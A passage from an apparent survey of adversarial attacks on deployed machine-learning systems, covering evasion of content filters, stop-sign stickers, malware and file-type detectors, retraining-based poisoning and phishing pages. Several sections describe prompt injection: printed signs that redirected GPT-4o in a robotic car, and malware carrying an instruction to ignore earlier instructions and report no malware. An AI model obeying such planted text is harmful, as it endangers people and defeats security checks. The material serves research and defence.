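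RayS offered a much better trade-off between total queries and flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32/255, the ordinary version needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under a similar rule, the stealthy version would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes were noticeable but left the content intact, which is enough for someone posting forbidden pictures. The commercial detector was harder to evade than the research models, presumably because it accepts only whole brightness levels, so the attack could not measure distances finer than 1/255.

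Score-based attacks would do badly when measured by the number of flagged queries. They usually start from the blocked picture and submit versions that are still blocked until they succeed, so the service flags nearly every query. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that security filters would reveal scores.

### Services that remember

A ban after ten flags uses only the filter's decisions, while a stateful detector also checks how similar the queries are to one another. It stores a compact record of each picture and compares each new picture with those records. If too many are nearly identical, it treats them as parts of one attack and can refuse to answer or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two such detectors, one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner from 2020 and another called Blacklight from 2022.

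Query attacks send the kind of near-identical pictures that such a detector is designed to detect. The 100 pictures for one gradient estimate are copies of the same picture with faint patterns added, and the last few blends in a search for the boundary may differ by less than one brightness level. The detector also counts accepted queries, so the small-step search, which avoids flags by sending more pictures, would become easier to detect.

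With a stateful detector, the service's answer depends on previous queries, so the service is no longer a fixed classifier. An attacker may get a useful answer to the first query but not to the hundredth. The test-time defences described earlier, by contrast, handle each picture on its own.

The detector's design determines how easily an attacker can avoid it. If it tracks each account separately, the attacker can divide the queries among many accounts, as Papernot and colleagues suggested in 2016 with "colluding users". Tracking all accounts together prevents this, but the service then has to store and search everyone's pictures. A strict similarity threshold will also catch honest customers who upload a burst of photographs or repost a popular image. Loosening the threshold lets an attacker take larger steps, or crop and recolour the picture between queries, though this makes the measurements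 noisier. A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows how the detector compares pictures, as was the case for the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

Storing past queries, in any form, does not help a service stop a transfer attack that works on the first attempt. The attacker does all the searching on a local surrogate model and sends the service only one image, which resembles no earlier query.

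### Should the attacker have unlimited queries?

Eykholt and colleagues object to research that assumes overly strong attackers, including attackers with free, unlimited queries. Probing a model looks very different from normal use, and they report that simple detection techniques can stop existing attacks before they start, though they acknowledge this may not hold for every application.

A query limit can be a legitimate part of a threat model if the operator enforces it. A company decides how many queries its server answers, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum accordingly treat the number of queries left as part of what an attacker has. Computation is different, because a defender can't stop an attacker who has the network from running another thousand steps on their own computer. Athalye and colleagues wrote, in a sentence that Eykholt's team quotes, "It is not meaningful to restrict the computational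 power of an adversary artificially".

Existing rate limits often slow query attacks without making them impractical. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the rates that commercial face services allow. Azure's free tier accepts 20 requests a minute, so 10,000 queries would take a little over eight hours. At the default paid rate of ten a second, they would take about 17 minutes.

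Secret limits constrain attackers even less. Platforms reveal little about how they filter content, but an attacker can learn the rules by losing a few accounts, and can buy more. Attackers may also be able to avoid losing accounts. The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested charged the same for flagged and accepted queries, because its customers are supposed to send it sexual images. If a social network used the same detector, an attacker could practise on it as a paying customer and upload only the finished picture to the network.

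Eykholt and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against attacks that need thousands of flagged queries to the system they target. It is weaker against transfer attacks, which succeeded on most of the pictures in the August 2026 tests, at least by the looser measure of success. An operator who relies on query limits still needs to know how the model performs against attacks prepared on another model. For attacks that use queries, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that each operator can decide how much weight to give each. They also suggest judging defences by how many flagged queries an attacker needs to succeed.

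## Traffic signs: from the image to the whole vehicle

An attacker who uploads a picture to an online service controls every pixel, but a car takes its own pictures. To make the car misread a stop sign, an attacker has to change the sign itself in a way that works from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did this with a few black and white stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*.

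### Stickers that work from many angles

A change of a few brightness levels would probably not survive the trip from a computer to the street. A printer can't reproduce it exactly, a camera may not record it, and the attacker has no control over the background behind the sign. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for one visible pattern δ that would fool a classifier in many photographs of the same sign:

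minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*).

The average is over the photographs xᵢ. Some were real, taken from different distances and angles, and the program made others by cropping the picture or changing its brightness. The loss L is small when the classifier gives the label y* that the attacker wants. Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern to match the sign in each photograph, and the mask M confines the pattern to where the stickers will go. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together each colour's distances from all the colours the printer can make. With a printer that has only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and white would score zero.

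To place the mask, the team first computed a pattern over the whole sign, using an ℓ1 penalty to concentrate the change in the most vulnerable spots. They then restricted the stickers to those spots and recomputed the pattern.

They attacked two classifiers of their own. One was trained on 17 common American signs and had a clean accuracy of 91%. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and had a clean accuracy of 95.7%. The laboratory test used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier output the chosen speed limit, which was 45 for the American classifier and 80 for the German one.

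| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |

A person cropped each picture to the sign before classification. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the attacker's chosen label only 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though the label was wrong in at least 90% of cases.

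This attack already drops the perturbation budget. The λ term penalizes large changes, but no ε limits them. The stickers are visible, and Eykholt and colleagues relied on people ignoring graffiti. The other two classic assumptions remain, since the classifier was fixed and the attackers had its parameters and the skill to use them.

A car also has to find the sign in the scene, which it does with an object detector. One reply to the sticker attack was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeated that such signs did not yet endanger detectors, which are more common in autonomous vehicles than plain classifiers. By then, Eykholt's team had adapted its method to attack a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful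 physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer and colleagues ask why an attacker who wanted cars to crash at a junction would use adversarial perturbations. The attacker could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Every classifier will miss a fallen sign, in any light and from any angle, and knocking one down requires no knowledge of machine learning.

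A self-driving car also has to cope with signs that blow over in the wind, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. Even a perfect sign classifier would not help at a junction where the sign is missing, so the car needs a control system that stays safe without the sign. Gilmer and colleagues therefore see no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny changes to an image but misreads ordinary signs more often.

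A fallen stop sign also affects human drivers, so someone is likely to report it, whereas a sign with a few stickers still looks like a stop sign to them and may stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can strengthen an attack, for example by delaying its discovery. But attackers do not have to be subtle, so a defence that assumes they are leaves out simpler attacks.

### Errors an attacker can rely on

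The test set attack, which uses unaltered pictures, takes even less effort. The American classifier in the sticker study got 9% of its test pictures wrong, so an attacker who submitted eight at random would have a better than even chance of at least one error. Gilmer and colleagues found a real version of this attack on Twitter, where people posted pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog. One showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The posters presumably had no special expertise, and they knew nothing about the model's design.

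From this, Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow disagrees. He thinks the volume of errors usually doesn't matter for security, and asks whether they are easy to find and repeat and whether several models share them. For example, the altered pictures produced by the fast gradient sign method are a vanishingly small part of all possible pictures, yet most undefended models get them wrong, and anyone with the gradient can produce one on demand.

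Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker is present. If that share is q,

expected error = (1 − q) × clean error + q × error under attack.

The paper reproduces a comparison of three models in which one defended model beat the undefended one only if q was at least 7.1%, and the third model was never the best choice. The threshold depends on the models and the attack, but very few stop signs carry adversarial stickers, so by this formula the classifier with the lower clean error would probably be the better choice.

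Goodfellow's emphasis on repeatable errors seems right for driving. A car's camera captures a sign in many frames, and a chance mistake in one frame may disappear in the next, while an effective adversarial sticker keeps causing the same mistake. Knocking the sign over meets his criteria even better, however, because the effect is predictable, repeatable and the same for every model.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

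Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs (one could do both), which gave five combinations of car and sign.

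The tests used three published hiding attacks, which are meant to stop a car from detecting a sign. These were the detector version of the RP2 sticker method, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two surrogate detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Each car drove past the altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

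Of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs of car and sign, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, both against the same car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while transfer between research models in the original papers averaged 51.6%. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in those papers, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested here.

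Transfer between research models therefore poorly predicted whether an attack would work on these cars, as did success on another car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their sample represents at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, though for four of those brands they tested only one model.

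### What memory does to a success rate

Wang and colleagues also found that cars can keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds. These cars apparently store the sign's position and discard it only after driving past.

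Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. Let fⱼ be the attack's success rate on stretch j. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work on every stretch, so its chance of success is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

To make the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% on each, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

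Wang and colleagues re-scored the three hiding attacks in this way, using stop signs and white-box access to research detectors.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly from 20 to 30 metres away but only 10% of the time from 5 to 10 metres, and a car that remembers the signs it has detected needs to see a sign clearly only once. For appearing attacks, further refinement makes almost no difference when the car has memory. One published improvement raised the average success rate over frames by about 22 percentage points, but the success rate with memory rose from 98.2% to 100%.

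Memory can't fully explain the 28 failures, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successes were against a car that did. Poor transfer probably accounts for much of the difference. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, so it could understate how often hiding works, since stickers that fool a detector at 20 metres may well fool it at 15. The slow speed made the attacks harder too. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but just over two seconds at 30 mph, so at the higher speed it has fewer chances to store the sign.

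The original sticker attack makes a classifier read one sign as another, a case Wang and colleagues discuss but did not test. The effect on the car depends on whether a later reading overwrites an earlier one. In Eykholt and colleagues' laboratory test, the graffiti stickers failed five times, always at 5 or 10 feet. A car that kept its first reading might store the false speed limit, while one that updated its reading might correct the error, possibly too late to stop.

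### Plain words on a sign

Some experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in words. Such a model can read text in an image, so an attacker may not need a special pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robotic car. They placed a second vehicle in the car's path, so the right command was to stop. On or beside that vehicle, they put a sign printed with an instruction to proceed. They varied the lighting and the positions, and counted how often the model gave the command to move forward.

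| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

In one example, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The attackers did not know the model's parameters, but they knew its instructions and could query it beforehand. They used a program to choose the signs' wording and appearance. In a simulated drone landing, GPT-4o followed the optimised signs 72.75% of the time, compared with 25.5% for signs with chosen words but plain colours, so some expertise helped.

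*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who has no access to the model and doesn't know what task the user has set. Attacks with printed text still succeeded more than 80% of the time against a camera-equipped ground vehicle, across changes in distance, lighting, text rotation and motion blur. Software agents face a similar problem with instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

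Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied a simulated household robot that fetches objects. Stickers in the room bore the name of the object it was looking for. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in many of these the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. The robot stored the false label in its map of the room, where it remained after the sticker was out of view. This memory helped the attacker, as the formula for appearing attacks would predict. The 59 episodes came from a set of 1,199, most of which the robot couldn't complete even without an attack. Iranmanesh and Liu had modified the robot's software so that a model that responds to text could overrule the original detector, which they considered immune to such stickers. Their result therefore applies to robots with that design.

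A vehicle can't ignore all text, because some of it is there to keep people safe. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model obeyed a misleading advertisement and turned right. When told to drive forward, it also ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign. With an added framework that checked whether each sign fitted the rest of the scene, the model stopped at the closed road. In a drone test, the framework also rejected a "Safe to land" sign on a roof with people on it.

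Each of these signs is a new object that the attacker adds to the scene, so a norm ball hardly describes the attack. The model reads the sign's words correctly, and its mistake is to obey the attacker who wrote them.

### What robust accuracy says about a vehicle

Robust accuracy could help a manufacturer choose between two sign detectors for the same car, if the attacks in the test resemble stickers and posters. It is measured on single pictures, so it doesn't give the chance that the car will miss a stop sign. A 50% attack success rate per stretch of road can become 3% or 97% for the whole vehicle, depending on the attacker's goal. That figure also changes with the car's speed and its rule for updating a stored sign.

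Map data could also change the result. No map showed the signs on the roof, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine camera readings with map data. A car that did so might use the map to identify a stop sign at a junction even if stickers hid it or someone had knocked it over. It might also discount a sign that the map doesn't show, but it would then need some way to accept temporary signs at roadworks.

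Other sensors help with some errors more than others. A distance sensor can't read a speed limit, but it could detect the vehicle in front of Burbano and colleagues' robotic car, and an emergency brake that the language model didn't control could prevent the collision. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) recommend combining different kinds of input because this makes attacks harder. They also observe that physical attacks on video tend to work in some frames and fail in others, and suggest using this inconsistency to detect attacks. A car that stores the first reading and stops checking couldn't detect the inconsistency.

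Additional components can bring their own weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed products with full access and found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not remove these vulnerabilities. A test of the vehicle would therefore have to treat each full approach to a junction as one trial and record whether the car stopped, including approaches where the sign is on the ground.

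## Malware detectors: attacks that must keep a program working

An attacker who alters a malicious program must make sure it still runs and does its harm, which is a stricter requirement than making a sticker on a stop sign work through a camera. Biggio and colleagues allowed for this in their PDF attack by only adding keywords, but they still limited the distance between the keyword counts of the original and altered files. For programs in general, such a distance is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

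### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes problem space from feature space. Problem space contains real objects, such as apps, PDF files or network traffic, and feature space contains the lists of numbers that the classifier receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). An attack in feature space produces a new list, x + δ. To fool a real detector, the attacker also needs a working file z′ whose features are x + δ. Finding that file is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

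The problem hardly arises with photographs, because any list of legal pixel values is a picture. For software, φ usually has no inverse and no gradient. Many programs can share the same features, and many lists of features match no program. For example, suppose a detector records a file's total size and the size of the images stored in it. An attack that treats the two numbers as independent could produce features for a 10-kilobyte file containing 40 kilobytes of images, which cannot exist.

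An ℓp limit on δ doesn't ensure that a modified program still works. DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, uses features that are either 1 or 0, depending on whether an app contains a particular permission, web address or other component. With an ℓ∞ budget below 1, the attacker could only change features to fractions, such as 0.3 of a permission, and with a budget of 1, the attacker could change every feature. An ℓ0 limit counts whole features but treats them all alike. Removing the one component that connects to the internet could stop a program from sending out stolen passwords, while adding a hundred unused components might not affect it. The limit is meant to keep a photograph's original label valid, but whether a program is malicious depends on what it does when it runs, however much of the file has changed.

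### What an edit has to preserve

Pierazzi and colleagues replace the distance limit with four constraints:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain edits, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The program must keep its malicious function. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so in practice the attacker runs a set of tests on both.
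- **Plausibility.** The result should look like a genuine program to an analyst who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The edit must survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that the program never uses.

In attacks on images, the norm limit serves as both the second and the third constraint. In software the two are separate, since a program full of pointless code may work perfectly and still look absurd. The last constraint excludes some published attacks, including an earlier one on Android detectors that only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The apps kept working, but a defender could undo the attack by looking for permissions that the app never uses.

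Meeting these constraints often changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, η, so the features of the finished program are

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

Suppose an attacker adds a map display because it has a weight of −0.8 in a linear detector. The code for the map needs permission to read the phone's location, which has a weight of +0.5, so the score falls by only 0.3. In an app that already has the permission, the same code would lower the score by 0.8. How much a piece of code lowers the score therefore depends on the program that receives it, whereas a spammer's list of good words works equally well in every message.

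Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that the four constraints place on the features. A proof that no permitted change of features fools a detector would therefore cover working malware too. A feature-space attack guarantees that a real attack exists if the attacker can produce every permitted change of features in a working program. Otherwise, a real attack may still exist, but the feature-space attack may not correspond to any program.

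### Adding harmless code to Android malware

To show that working attacks are possible, Pierazzi and colleagues added pieces of code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones and made sure the added code never ran. Their attacker knew the detector's weights and chose pieces by their total effect on the score, including side effects. The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious.

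Every app that the program built evaded DREBIN, usually after a few minutes of computation. This 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the code-editing software crashed. The team checked that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but did not test every malicious function because the added code never runs.

The attack was just as successful against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly. The attacker had to add more features, but this took little effort. Hardening also made the detector worse at recognising unaltered malware. Of 5,952 unaltered malicious test apps, DREBIN recognised 5,330 and Sec-SVM recognised 4,108, so DREBIN missed 10% and Sec-SVM missed 31%. This comparison doesn't account for any difference in false alarms. A higher miss rate helps an attacker who uses the test set attack.

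### The Cylance bypass

Cylance PROTECT was a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get most malware past the network by attaching text from a popular computer game. According to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019), Cylance had apparently trained the product to ignore the game, perhaps because the game had caused too many false alarms. The added text did nothing when the program ran, so attackers did not have to rewrite the malware.

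Skylight's founders, quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, reported that the bypass worked on all ten of the leading malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's public advisory, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gave the reported rate as about 85% and added that Cylance had measured 50% in its own tests. According to the advisory, the attack took little effort at either rate.

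Cylance admitted the flaw but, as SC Media reported, disputed the description "universal bypass". By 21 July, three days after the announcement, it had sent customers an automatic patch. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text but thought other attacks using the remaining features were almost certainly possible.

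Skylight's researchers needed expertise to find the network's bias towards the game, but an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could then use it on any program. The assumption of an expert attacker therefore fits the discovery of this attack much better than its use. The assumption of a fixed classifier held for only three days after publication, at least for this text.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a program for a scanner that uses a language model to read code. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes a malware prototype containing an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and report that no malware was present. The instruction failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. The failure of one crude attempt is weak evidence that better ones would fail, since printed commands often redirected Burbano and colleagues' robotic car.

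### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's file router

An email provider can't practically run every malware scanner on every attachment. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail chooses which ones to run. A quick check first looks for known malware. Magika, a neural network, then helps identify the file's type, so that a PDF goes to a scanner for PDF malware and a Windows program to a scanner for Windows programs. Google had reported that Magika let 11% more files reach specialised scanners.

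Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious. But if it misidentifies a PDF as a Windows program, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find PDF malware. An attacker who causes this error can avoid the harder task of evading the right scanner.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so the team had white-box access to part of a deployed security system. The network reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, in three equal parts from the beginning, middle and end. In a test with 113 file types, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files when the altered files did not have to open. The team then repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, and required each file to remain valid in its original format. Changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, was enough for 90% of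 these files, and with no limit on the number of changes the attack always succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues report the number of changed bytes because it roughly measures how hard an attack is and lets them compare defences. They do not regard it as a real limit on an attacker. Changing a thousand bytes in a web page's hidden comments leaves the visible page unchanged, and no person judges whether a file is malicious by looking at its bytes.

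The 90% is the rate at which Magika misidentified file types, not the rate at which malware got through Gmail. The team demonstrated one attack on the whole system, in which a malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and had to send it without its usual file extension because Gmail also uses extensions to route files. Some recipients' computers might fail to open such a file.

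### A defence with a key

The simplest defence was to train Magika again from a different random start and keep the new parameters private. With ten changed bytes, attacks computed on one such model fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters. But an attacker could train several substitutes on similar data and look for changes that fooled all of them. With enough substitutes, this worked nearly as well as having the target's parameters.

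As usual, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 99% to 97% when the network trained against changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% for fifteen. At Gmail's scale, even a small drop affects a very large number of people.

Google's deployed defence scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of the AES cipher. More rounds would hide the file's patterns from the network as well as from the attacker, and accuracy fell sharply when the team tried them. In the test, the attacker knew the method but not the key, and trained 512 substitute networks with other keys. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The attack may not have caused all of those successes, because random changes of that size also cause errors.

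Unlike most earlier defences, this one has something like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The operator can publish the design, keep one small secret, and train a new network with a new key if the secret leaks. The protection is still much weaker than encryption, because an attacker can find a change that works without recovering the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the key and parameters, or with many queries to the deployed system, could still succeed. The same team designed the defence and the attacks on it, so an independent test might give a higher figure than 20%.

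### Drift and retraining

Gmail's classifier changed because of an attack, but many security classifiers change regularly because the things they classify change. Malware authors adopt new techniques, and honest developers start using components that used to appear mostly in malware. This is concept drift, a change over time in the patterns that a classifier has learned to predict. Drift can make a detector less accurate even if nobody designs an input to fool it. Operators respond by retraining on recent data, either at fixed intervals or when a program detects a drop in accuracy.

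Drift makes attacks harder to measure. If Pierazzi and colleagues had trained DREBIN on apps from 2017 and attacked it with apps from 2018, they could not have told whether an app evaded detection because of their edits or because it was new. They therefore divided the apps at random rather than by date. This isolates the effect of the attack but doesn't show how long the attack would keep working. Their collection of harmless code is useful only while the detector's weights stay roughly the same.

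Network intrusion detectors are well suited to studying this because traffic changes constantly. A detector usually works from summaries of each connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, partly because so much traffic is encrypted. Its operator can add recent traffic to the training data and retrain it. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticise research in which the attacker knows everything about the detector or can test it as often as they like. The detector is one of the best protected parts of a network, and an intruder who had already taken control of it would have little need for adversarial examples.

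The features of a connection also depend on one another. Ten packets with an average gap of 0.1 seconds take 0.9 seconds in total. An attack in feature space might raise the duration to 2 seconds and lower the average gap to 0.05 seconds, but no real connection of ten packets can have both values. Other features, such as the number of bytes returned, depend on how the target computer responds.

### A detector that retrains every day

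*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes an attacker who has full access to a detector on one day but needs a day or two to prepare. By then, the detector has retrained on a random sample of all the traffic so far. The retraining data contain no adversarial examples.

The experiment used a public dataset of simulated network traffic and three kinds of detector: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters along its input), and a linear support vector machine. The table gives their accuracy under PGD attacks.

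| Detector | No attack | Attack on the same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

One retraining undid most of the damage, but accuracy overstates the recovery because it includes harmless traffic, and an intruder cares only about the intrusions. The neural network detected all intrusions before the attack and 50.1% under it. It detected 89.6% after one retraining but only 86.1% after two, which means it still missed about one altered intrusion in seven after the second.

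The support vector machine's complete recovery is surprising because its score is linear, and an attack on one linear model usually has some effect on another with similar weights. elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recovery by a shift in the weights, but three days of one dataset can't show whether other detectors would shift as much. The attacks also changed the features directly, so some of the altered connections may not match any real traffic.

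The attack in this experiment works well on the first day but poorly afterwards, because the attacker keeps using the gradients of a single outdated model. A retrained detector is another model trained on similar data. Nasr and colleagues tested this situation using new random starts, and the success rate also fell sharply, but it rose again when the attacker trained more substitute models. An attacker who expects retraining could train several detectors on different samples of traffic and look for changes that fool them all. This requires data similar to the target's, which elShehaby and Matrawy doubt an outsider could get. One published attack they examined assumed access to half of the target's training data.

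### Are gradient attacks realistic here?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, go further and question whether gradient attacks matter for intrusion detectors at all. An outsider can't see the detector's parameters or its answers, and can't change the features independently. They also cite the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. This part of the paper is an argument, not an experiment, and the lack of evidence is hard to interpret. An operator who discovers a missed intrusion may have no way of telling how the intruder chose the traffic's features.

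The argument is strong for a detector that an organisation trains on its own traffic and keeps private, but it doesn't apply to every security product. Gmail's router used a published model, and Skylight could analyse Cylance's product because Cylance sold it.

The paper's experiments compare about 2,200 neural network configurations under gradient attacks. Networks with fewer layers and a moderate number of features did best. With a budget of 0.5 (half a standard deviation for a numerical feature), attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, but more than half the time against deeper networks that used all 123 features, even after adversarial training.

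Choosing a smaller network takes no extra work, so the result could be useful. But the paper attributes part of the advantage to gradient masking, because units that output zero pass no gradient back to the attacker. An attack that doesn't rely on the network's own gradients might show that the small network is less robust than it appears, as with the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

elShehaby and Matrawy consider blind changes, such as random padding, the most practical attack on an intrusion detector. These need no knowledge of the model and no feedback, so retraining probably makes little difference to them. They are also unreliable, and sometimes make malicious traffic easier to detect.

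### How retraining can help an attacker

Retraining a malware detector fixes some errors and introduces others. elShehaby and Matrawy cite research on "negative flips", in which an update makes a model misjudge an input it previously handled correctly. A patient attacker can keep a blocked file and try it again after each update. If every update had an independent 10% chance of letting the file through, the attacker would have a better than even chance of success within seven updates. Real updates are not independent, since each new model learns from much of the same data, so the wait could be much longer.

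Correcting a detector's errors can also create weaknesses. If Loeb's explanation is right, Cylance's bias towards the game came from an attempt to reduce false alarms. The change made the product more accurate for people who played the game, but gave Skylight the text it needed to evade detection.

The greater danger is an attacker who can influence the new training data, which turns evasion into poisoning. As Apruzzese and colleagues describe, an organisation may use its own traffic as examples of harmless behaviour. An intruder who controls a computer on the network contributes to that traffic. Suppose a detector retrains every night and flags any upload more than 20% larger than the largest one in its training data, which is initially 100 megabytes. The intruder uploads 120 megabytes on the first day, 144 on the second and about 173 on the third. On the fourth day the detector accepts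 207. Without retraining, it would have flagged the 144 megabytes on the second day.

An operator can reduce this risk by checking new data before training on them, or by keeping a set of older, trusted examples that every new model has to classify correctly. Both precautions slow the response to real drift. Anyone testing a retrained detector therefore has to specify how often it is updated, where the new data come from, and how much of the data an attacker can supply.

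## Phishing pages: how much expertise an attacker needs

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or an online service to collect visitors' passwords. Security companies use image classifiers to recognise these imitations, so phishers have a financial reason to fool the classifiers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of how attackers do this. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined a security company's records.

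### A month of uncertain pages

The company's phishing detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as identifying logos, comparing a page's appearance with genuine sites and finding login forms. It outputs a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The system blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. Phishers never see the score. To learn anything, they would have to subscribe to the product, open their own page and wait to see whether the company blocks it.

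The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Among those linked to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, it was uncertain about 9,174. Two members of the team searched the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had 100, after reviewing about 4,600. The rest of the screenshots they reviewed had confused the detector for unrelated reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background. The table shows what the phishers had done on the 100 pages.

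| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
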